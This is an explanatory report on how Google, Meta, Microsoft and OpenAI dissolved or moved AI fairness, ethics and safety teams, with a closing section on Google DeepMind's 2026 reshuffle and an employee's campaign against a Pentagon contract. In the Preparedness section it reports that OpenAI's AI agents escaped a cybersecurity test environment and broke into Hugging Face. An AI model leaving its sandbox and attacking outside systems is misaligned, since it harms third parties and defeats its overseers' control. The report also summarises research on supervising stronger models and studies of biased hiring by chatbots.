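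### Affinity groups and recruitment

Both companies kept their employee groups. Meta's memo described them as open to all, and Google told MediaPost that it would keep its groups and continue working with educational institutions (*Google Drops Equitable Hiring Initiatives*). Recruitment changed more. Meta promised to keep looking for candidates from different backgrounds, but its managers no longer have to follow a rule about who is on the shortlist when they hire AI researchers.

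Many AI researchers also rely on affinity groups outside their employers, such as Black in AI, Women in Machine Learning and Queer in AI, which technology companies partly fund. In 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP refused Google's sponsorship over its treatment of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell.

After the 2025 cuts, the companies also became more reluctant to support diversity efforts. Black Enterprise reported that Google removed the word "underrepresented" from a website about its grants. In June 2025 CNBC reported that more than 50 diversity organisations had disappeared from a list of groups that Google's US policy staff fund. There is little public evidence on how much the AI affinity groups have lost, or whether fewer of their members now get jobs.

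The affinity groups' own survey closed in March 2024, before most of the cuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues warned that the diversity programmes an employer runs may not match the effect its staff perceive. Ending a programme that did little would not make a workplace much worse. A second survey could test whether the cuts made workplaces worse, but no employer officially supported the first one, and companies have less reason to help now.

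Google, Meta and Microsoft have stopped publishing their diversity reports. Microsoft said it would use stories and videos instead. In HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025), workplace consultant Abi Adamson said that companies that stop reporting are "also ending transparency around discrimination".

### The federal government and "woke AI"

Trump's administration also objected to fairness work on AI systems themselves. An order of 23 January 2025 called for AI "free from ideological bias". In March WIRED reported that the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models with the help of companies and universities, had changed its agreement with these partners. The institute no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it wanted from them, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological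 bias". Under the earlier agreement, it had encouraged work on discrimination by models based on race, sex, age or wealth. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

An April 2025 order had less to do with AI but may matter more to fairness staff. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group. For example, a minimum height for police officers excludes more women than men. Most fairness tests check for this kind of effect. Ethics staff had told Ahlawat and colleagues that a legal requirement was their most effective argument, and the order made federal enforcement less likely. But it could not repeal the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue.

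In July 2025 Trump signed an order against "woke" AI in federal purchasing. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said at the signing, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with an unnamed model, plainly Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI. Its definition of DEI covers the distortion of facts about race or sex, but also concepts that many fairness researchers use, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

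Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A company that violates its contract and does not fix the violation may have to pay to remove its model.

The detailed rules, which the White House budget office issued on 11 December 2025, are milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeated the two principles but left out "such as DEI", the order's example of an ideological dogma. Suppliers must provide a usage policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for the instructions that steer a model, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government.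 Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* observed that the rules do not ban any particular model.

They also do not forbid a company to employ fairness researchers or test its models for discrimination. They may even create some work for such staff, since someone has to run the bias tests that agencies ask for. The greater effect may be on companies' voluntary choices, because a company that sells one model to everybody has a reason to avoid any adjustment that an official might call ideological.

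Critics of the rules mainly argue that they are weak and that the government applies them selectively. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objected that suppliers test their own models and that complaints about biased answers usually go to the supplier. Agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and most of the large developers, including xAI, already had contracts. xAI's chatbot Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and arguments used by Holocaust deniers. Civil society groups, including Hickok's own, told the budget office that Grok broke the neutrality rule. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, at a price of 42 cents per agency for 18 months.

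Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put the rules into their purchasing policies. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

### Court rulings and state laws

The courts have mostly left the January 2025 order on contractors in place. A federal judge in Maryland blocked important parts of it in February 2025, partly because they were too vague. An appeals court suspended that ruling within weeks and overturned it in February 2026 because, it said, the order only required contractors to obey existing discrimination law. The appeals court did not list the programmes that break that law, so companies still have to guess which ones do. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that white, male or straight workers do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. This gave employers another reason to worry about programmes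 reserved for particular groups.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's employment discrimination rules have explicitly covered software that helps choose or assess workers. Employers must keep related records for four years, and whether they tested for bias can count for or against them in court. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect.

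Trump attacked the Colorado law in another order, signed the same day as the budget office's rules. He argued that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to give false answers to avoid different results for different groups, and he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Because the president cannot cancel a state law by himself, a company that sells hiring software across the country still has a legal reason to test whether it disadvantages women or Black applicants, although the federal government has largely stopped asking for such tests.

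### What happened to fairness in company reports

Google publishes a yearly account of its responsible AI work, and fairness has almost disappeared from it.

| Google's report | Main material on fairness |
|---|---|
| For 2023 | A section on avoiding unfair bias, with photographs and videos of 19 people for training staff to label skin tone, and a project with Howard University to improve speech recognition for African American English |
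| February 2025 | One stated goal of "minimizing unfair bias", and two standard bias tests of Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download |
| February 2026 | No section on fairness, and one mention of "equity", about eye tests for Aboriginal communities in Australia |

One of the two tests of Gemma in Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) is BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question might describe an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them could not use the phone. If the text does not reveal the answer, the model should reply that it cannot tell. A second version makes the answer clear, and the model must give it even when it fits the stereotype, so a model can't pass by avoiding awkward facts.

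Google's *Progress Report* (2026) concentrates on newer dangers, such as AI agents that act on a user's behalf, cyberattacks and the manipulation of users. It reports more than 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, so testing continued. It does not discuss fairness, though Google may still be measuring it. According to ConductAtlas, Google's AI Principles still contained a promise to "avoid unfair bias" in March 2026, as part of a longer sentence about testing. In the 2018 version, it was one of seven main objectives.

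Hickok found that the model card for xAI's Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both published BBQ results for new models, as well as tests of whether their models treat left-wing and right-wing views evenly. Political slant has become a standard meaning of "bias" in AI, alongside the older meaning of unfair treatment of women and minorities.

### The argument over fairness teams

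Critics argue that fairness teams build contested political judgments into products and present them as technical corrections. Gemini is a good example. When someone asks for a picture of a nurse, the mix of people shown could match the profession in the user's country, the population of the world, or an ideal of equality, and no measurement can determine which it should be. Google made this choice for its users without telling them.

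The mathematics of fairness supports the critics on this point. Suppose a bank uses software to flag loan applicants likely to default. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would default. In both groups the software catches 80% of the future defaulters, and 80% of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people in group A who would have repaid (10 of 50), compared with 5% in group B (4 of 80). Jon Kleinberg, Alexandra Chouldechova and others proved in 2016 and 2017 that an imperfect system cannot equalise all three rates when the groups' true default rates differ. Someone has to choose which inequality to accept, and an ethics team has no special authority to make that choice for the public.

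In a study published in 2024, David Rozado gave political questionnaires to 24 language models, and most of the conversational ones scored left of centre. Models without the final stage of training, in which developers shape a chatbot's behaviour, scored close to the centre, though their answers were often incoherent. This suggests that developers' choices affect a chatbot's political lean, but it does not show that fairness teams made those choices, because many other people write and rate the examples used in that stage.

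The case for keeping fairness teams is that discrimination by AI systems can be measured and someone has to do it. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three language models on real résumés, changing only the names. The models preferred names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and names associated with women in 11%. They never preferred a Black man's name to a white man's. An employer who checked only whether the chosen candidates were qualified would probably not notice the bias.

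Fairness research has more recently found evidence of the kind of discrimination that Trump's orders condemn. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave leading chatbots a more realistic hiring task, with details such as a company's culture and a demand for selective hiring. They used the field's usual method, changing an applicant's apparent race or sex and comparing the results. With these details, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in how often they recommended an interview. If they are right, some employers may be using software that discriminates against white men.

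A company that closes its fairness team therefore loses the means to detect discrimination in either direction. The critics' objection applies more to the decision, made after measurement, about how to change the product. Companies could leave that decision to executives and disclose it, as the federal rules partly require. If Google had told Gemini's users that it was adding ethnic variety to their pictures, and let them turn this off, they would have had less reason to suspect a hidden agenda, although Gemini would still have produced historically inaccurate pictures of Vikings.

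## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: safety and ethics teams dissolved

OpenAI closed three of its best-known ethics teams between May 2024 and February 2026. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that it had closed a fourth, which OpenAI denies. The teams worked on severe dangers from capable AI systems, not on race or gender, so the dispute over "woke AI" hardly affected them.

| Team | Task | Known resources | What happened | Who took over the work |
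|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much more intelligent than people | A promised 20% of computing power | Closed, May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for such AI | Not published | Closed, October 2024 | The chief economist and other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | Seven staff | Closed, early 2026 | Other teams |
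| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks | A leader's post advertised at $555,000 a year | Reported closed, July 2026; OpenAI says it still exists | Separate leaders for each type of risk, under the head of safety |

### Superalignment and the 20% promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve its problem. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its co-founders, and Jan Leike, who had worked on training models with human feedback. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the team. Compute is the processing power of the chips that train and run models, and AI researchers rarely have as much as they want.

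The team's best-known experiment shows what it needed the chips for. People may one day have to supervise systems that understand more than they do. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, so Collin Burns and colleagues put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. To measure the result they used

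(*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak one, and *c* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from correct answers. If the three were 60%, 75% and 90%, the strong model would have recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, with a change that let GPT-4 trust its own confident answers over its teacher's, it performed about as well as GPT-3.5. The method worked much less well for judging which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how OpenAI trains its products.

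By the time Burns and colleagues published this in December 2023, Sutskever had lost most of his influence. In November, he and other board members had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Sutskever, who had changed sides, gave up his board seat.

Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on 14 May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Three days later, Leike wrote that he had disagreed for some time with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

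OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved the team and said it was integrating the staff more deeply into its other research. Altman replied that Leike was right and the company had "a lot more to do". John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend. He left in August for Anthropic, a rival lab, which Leike had joined in May.

*Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to using 20% of the company's computing power. The sources also said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%.

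How the promise is calculated makes a large difference. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power in July 2023, so that the promise was worth 20 units. The team would get five units a year if the 20 were spread over four years, or 20 a year if it received the full amount every year. If the company's computing power doubled annually, it would have 800 units by the fourth year, and the team's share that year would be 0.6% on the first reading and 2.5% on the second. A researcher who took "20%" to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power would have expected 160 units that year.

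In the summer of 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the promise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that it had always covered safety work across the whole company and not one team. OpenAI had written in the original announcement that many teams would contribute, which gives him some support. But it had also described the team's work as additional to what it was already doing about misuse, bias and the safety of current products. Counting all of that towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep, and outsiders would need figures for the company's use of computing power to check even this looser version.

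### The exit agreements

Leike could criticise OpenAI in public, but most people who left before him had signed agreements not to. Kelsey Piper reported why they had signed in Vox on 17 May 2024, the day Leike posted his criticisms.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that vested, or became theirs to keep, over several years. When people left, OpenAI asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They had to keep the agreement secret, so they could not explain their silence. Those who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested, which for many was worth millions of dollars. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales at which holders could turn their equity into cash. Because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, anyone excluded might have no other way to sell.

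Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, though he expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

Altman responded the day after Piper's article, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman in April 2023, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, since chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. Kwon's position was more awkward because he had signed a letter that plainly told a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days or lose vested equity.

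Within a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. It also removed that promise from its exit papers. In June it agreed to let former staff sell shares on the same terms as current staff. The affair helped persuade lawmakers to draft protections for AI whistleblowers.

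An ordinary employee who cannot publish a finding or delay a launch can still resign and talk about it. OpenAI's agreements removed that last option or made it very expensive. They also make the earlier record hard to interpret, because anyone who left quietly before May 2024 may have been content or protecting their savings.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI in 2018, led its AGI Readiness team. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The team advised the company on how prepared OpenAI, governments and society were for such systems.

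Brundage announced in October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. His tone was friendly. He wanted to work on policy with fewer ties to the industry, and thought he had done much of what he had set out to do at OpenAI. He accepted that a company must limit some of what its researchers publish, but wrote that OpenAI's limits had become too tight for him. On the team's main question, he wrote that OpenAI, the other leading labs and the world were all unready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

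The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members moved to various teams. The complaint about publishing came up again among the economists. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left after telling colleagues that the group was torn between doing rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Kwon wrote to staff afterwards that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. OpenAI said it had widened the scope of its economic research. A lab that sells AI has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs, so these economists were in much the same position as the Google researchers who wrote about bias in search.

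Some of Brundage's other projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that was then a month old. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, Altman had announced the team on 25 September 2024, the day Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, unexpectedly resigned. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. It never had an obvious product to examine or test to run, so its influence was hard to judge and the team was easy to close.

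In early 2026, OpenAI closed the team led by Joshua Achiam and moved its seven members to other teams. It described this as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Achiam stayed at OpenAI as "chief futurist", a new post studying how the world would change in response to AI, but had left the company by August.

Between these two closures, OpenAI also folded its Model Behavior team into a larger research group. The team of about 14 people shaped how OpenAI's models talk, and had worked on political bias and on chatbots' tendency to flatter users. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in 2025 that the move would bring this work closer to core model development.

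### Preparedness

The Preparedness team had more influence over launches than the other three teams because OpenAI had written its work into company policy. The Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, set risk levels for particular abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The team tested each new model, a group of senior staff reviewed the results, and the company's leaders decided whether the model's safeguards were good enough for release. The board could overrule the leaders. In September 2024, OpenAI also gave a committee of directors the power to delay a launch over safety concerns.

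The team changed leaders often. The first, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. A later leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had founded Facebook's Society and AI Lab in 2018 and became OpenAI's head of recruiting in 2025. That December, OpenAI advertised for a successor at $555,000 a year plus equity, and Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

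In July 2026 Chen put all of OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety staff under a head of research. Reporting to a head of research usually helps safety researchers see models early, but Glaese is also responsible for the research that makes those models more capable.

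During a cybersecurity test that month, a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness a few weeks after the attack, as part of "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It told the technology site TNW that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The framework's current version covers these three kinds of risk. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that the *Financial Times* had described this same arrangement. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what to call it, and nobody seems to have lost a job.

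Splitting the work by subject makes some sense, since a biologist and a hacker need very different skills. According to Constantin's original article, the drawback is that no single team now sees all of the work. Jain presumably does, but she also runs the rest of OpenAI's safety work, and her own manager runs research.

OpenAI kept the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the rules after a model called Astra came close to the "critical" level for cyberattacks. New monitoring would add about 20% to the computing power needed. This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised to Superalignment, which was a research budget. The increase suggests that OpenAI will use substantially more computing power for safety work once a failure has become public.

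OpenAI has also begun to bring in outside assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes placing staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on OpenAI's premises to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The company set rules for settling disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessors work for other organisations, so OpenAI can't dismiss them as it can its own researchers, though it can decline to invite them back.

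### The head of ethics

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in July 2026, less than a year after joining. She trained as a political theorist and was previously Meta's chief ethicist. According to *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (Ramesh, 2026), she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and debates about machine consciousness. A person familiar with her job told the *Financial Times* that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did not plan to replace her directly.

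OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that AI ethics did not belong to any single person or team, because researchers across the company considered it while building models. Meta and Microsoft had made a similar argument for moving ethics specialists into product groups, but OpenAI went further by describing ethics as part of the job of people who specialise in something else. One ethicist could hardly have examined everything at a company that size, so her departure may not have changed much in practice. But if everyone is responsible for ethics, a product team can't be sure whom to ask, and nobody is accountable when the company misses a problem.

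Bakalar has not publicly blamed OpenAI for her departure. In March she told the magazine *IE Insights* that a single multibillion-dollar company should not set the rules for technology that affects billions of people. *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* ("Silicon Valley's giants no longer need ethicists"; 波波夫, 2026), an essay from the research institute of the Chinese company Tencent, argues that commercial pressure drove her out of both Meta and OpenAI. She had joined Facebook's Responsible AI team in 2019, and Meta dispersed that team in 2023. But by Ramesh's account she stayed at Meta until August 2025, almost two years later, so the dispersal is unlikely to be why she left.

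The word "ethics" was already rare in the articles on OpenAI's website. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published there between December 2015 and July 2025. They counted how often 75 concepts came up each year, grouping related words such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", and then read the articles that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

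Only 16 of the articles (3.8%) used any form of the word "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. In 2024, the peak year, "ethics" appeared seven times, "risk" 386 times and "safety" 687 times. The article that used "ethics" most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer, and the word came from his old job title at Uber. OpenAI had filed 52 research articles under the heading "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. The company's academic papers used the word more often, in 31 of 180 (17%).

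Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI talks about safety and risk without drawing on academic ethics frameworks, and they connect this with ethics-washing. The first conclusion is well supported, though the word counts are cruder than they look. They are totals, so part of the rise after 2022 must come from OpenAI publishing more. Some words also have more than one meaning. "Policy" peaked in 2017, with 143 mentions, probably because in machine learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its next action.

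The connection with ethics-washing is weaker, because a company that wanted to use ethics for its reputation would presumably mention it more. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but it still does fairness research. In October 2024 it published a study of whether ChatGPT treats people differently according to their names, which can suggest a person's sex or race. OpenAI found no difference in the overall quality of the answers, and judged that less than 1% of the differences it did find reflected a harmful stereotype. It seems to treat fairness as one part of safety, where fairness research has to compete for staff with work on cyberattacks and biological weapons.

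### Dismissals in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister in January 2026. She was the vice-president in charge of product policy, the team that writes the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products and plans how to enforce them. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

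Before her dismissal, she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual conversations in ChatGPT. According to the *Journal*, she had told colleagues that it could harm users, that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers away from it, and that the company's defences against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

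Neither the complaint nor the evidence for it is public, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. The law treats a man's complaint of sex discrimination the same as a woman's, and an employer would be at fault if it ignored one because the accused was a useful critic. But as with Gebru and Mitchell at Google, a company ended the job of someone who was obstructing its plans and gave her conduct as the reason. The *Financial Times* reported in March that OpenAI had since shelved the adult mode indefinitely.

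Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation, which it did not name. Bloomberg reported that some of the information was about the design of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

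All three had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said he had been the company's technical contact for METR, the organisation that OpenAI allowed in for six days to examine what had happened. On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's leaders. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that they believe the company punished them for speaking up about safety. They also warned that other safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI answered that a "thorough investigation" had found clear violations, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

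OpenAI's reason would be serious if the information could have helped an attacker, and most companies would dismiss an engineer who passed on such details. It would be much less convincing if the three had told a trusted evaluator something it needed to understand the attack. Outsiders can't tell which was the case without knowing what the three shared and with whom. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer quoted by Nolan, thought California's whistleblower protection would probably not apply in either case, because it covers reports to the government or within the company but not to private groups.

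OpenAI had dismissed a safety researcher on similar grounds in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shown three outside researchers a safety planning document, with the sensitive parts removed, to get their comments. He had also warned the board that the company's security was poor. OpenAI said this warning had not led to his dismissal.

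Others left by choice, including David Robinson, who resigned after three and a half years. He was responsible for the safety reports that accompanied 12 of OpenAI's launches. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that he blamed a culture of hurrying from one launch to the next more than any missing rule, and wanted the labs to work as rigorously as nuclear plants do. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

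### Safety teams and fairness teams compared

OpenAI's reorganisations closely resemble the earlier ones at Meta, Microsoft and Google. It moved most of the staff to other teams and said the work would continue. Its wording was similar too. Chen wanted the Model Behavior team closer to the core models in 2025, as Meta had wanted its Responsible AI staff closer to its core products in 2023. In each case the company kept the specialists but lost a group whose own leader could take its disagreements to senior executives.

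OpenAI's promise of computing power has no exact counterpart among the fairness teams, which mostly needed staff and access to products. The closest is John Montgomery's assurance to Microsoft's Ethics and Society team in October 2022 that it was not going away, five months before he closed it. OpenAI's promise was more specific and public, so journalists and senators could ask what had happened to it, but OpenAI still dissolved the team.

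The status of the team's leaders did not protect it either. Gebru and Mitchell were two levels below the head of Google's AI research, while Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and sat on its board. But his power depended on his colleagues' willingness to follow him, and in November 2023 nearly all of them preferred Altman.

Safety researchers have had an easier time after leaving than ethics researchers. Leike and Schulman moved straight to a competitor, and Sutskever raised $1 billion for a new company within four months. Gebru set up a non-profit institute with money from foundations. One reason is that research on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful to customers, so rival labs bid for the people who do it. Showing that a product fails Black women has less commercial value to a competitor, unless its own product does better. High pay also makes it harder for researchers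 to stay independent, as Kokotajlo found, because someone with $1.7 million in a company's equity has a strong reason not to antagonize it.

Members of Congress responded to both kinds of dispute. Nine wrote to Google about Gebru, and Greg Casar, a Democrat, called the dismissal of the three safety researchers "outrageous" and promised to demand answers from OpenAI. The safety researchers could cite a recent and alarming example, the Hugging Face attack. Before that, people had for years dismissed their concerns as speculation about the future, while fairness researchers could point to harm that had already happened.

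The largest difference between the disputes at Google and OpenAI is the role of race and gender. Gebru and Mitchell complained about how Google treated women and Black employees as well as about its treatment of research, and many colleagues saw these as one dispute. Leike, Brundage and Robinson criticised OpenAI's priorities, its limits on publishing and its haste, but did not accuse it of discrimination, so the law that covered part of Gebru's complaint would not have protected them. In the one OpenAI case that centred on discrimination, the company accused the critic of it.

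## Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2026: reporting lines, resignations and written commitments

### Google moves its responsibility team

In late August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI rearranged its safety staff, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google was about to move roughly 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Woo had seen the email announcing the move and some of the staff's discussion of it on internal message boards.

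The team tested Google's models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to the summary of Woo's report in Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers need access to a version without the usual refusals, early enough for engineers to fix what they find. Researchers studying psychological effects need records of real conversations, or at least permission to run experiments with the product.

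Team members feared that they would see less of the Gemini developers' work and so would not know which questions to study. Google had made much the same argument in 2024, when it moved other responsible AI staff into DeepMind to be near the models. Some team members asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google turned them down.

Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes and said its responsibility teams would have more influence on safety if they were grouped together. That argument has some merit, since most of the former Responsible Innovation team had already moved to trust and safety, which is also part of global affairs.

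The new reporting line replaces one conflict of interest with another. The team used to report to managers who had models to launch. It now reports to managers who lobby governments, and who have reason both to want bad test results early and to keep them quiet. Much depends on details Google has not published, such as whether the team still gets access to unreleased models, who reviews its papers, and who settles its disagreements with Gemini's developers.

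### New leaders at DeepMind

The transfer was part of a wider effort to integrate DeepMind with the rest of Google. On 5 August Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the lab, stopped running it and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for the Gemini models, advanced research and the Gemini app, so one person oversees both the research and the product.

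In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains their messages to staff, Pichai and Hassabis said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on the long-term future of AI. Pichai also wrote that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that one of Google's main models was months behind schedule and that several leading researchers had gone to competitors, though Google did not give either as a reason for the change. Some DeepMind employees noticed that Hassabis had been a chief executive while Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice-president, and took this as a further loss of influence for the lab. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes how leadership shifted away from London and two competing explanations of why Hassabis stepped back.

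Hassabis had once tried to separate DeepMind from Google under a semi-independent board, but Pichai refused. He then decided that personal trust would work better, and told his biographer that he wanted a seat "at the table" to help decide safety questions when they arose. When the responsibility team moved a month after the reshuffle, Hassabis still had a senior title but no longer managed the lab.

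### Alex Turner and the Pentagon agreement

Alex Turner, a DeepMind alignment researcher, had already concluded that trying to influence decisions from inside the company did not work. He left on 9 June 2026 over a military contract and described his campaign against it in a short article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, and a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026).

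Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Turner objected that this allowed too much. Surveillance law was not written with AI in mind, so the government could legally use a model to analyse information about huge numbers of citizens. The terms also did not rule out weapons that choose their own targets. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". The company challenged the label in court. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

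Turner thought that Google could ignore a petition, and even the loss of 100 ordinary engineers, but not the loss of Jeff Dean. Dean, who had rejected Timnit Gebru's paper in 2020, was now Google's chief scientist and one of the leaders of Gemini. In 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal. In March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although Google had stayed silent on the matter. He also had lunch with Turner that month.

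Turner took a 25-page proposal to the lunch. He had drafted it during his holidays and revised it after advice from experts in military and surveillance law. Its proposed contract wording would forbid mass profiling and any targeting without human control, but permit uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a seven-member review body to advise on each contract. Google's cloud division, which sells to the government, would have two of the seats. The body could delay a deal by ten days at most.

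The body would rely on disclosure because it could not veto anything. Once a year, Google would have to tell all its AI staff about each time executives had overruled it. Google could dissolve the body only after giving notice and revealing any unresolved breaches. Turner had watched the company drop its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025 and wanted the next change to be harder to make quietly. He also included clauses he expected to trade away, such as a right to appeal to Alphabet's board.

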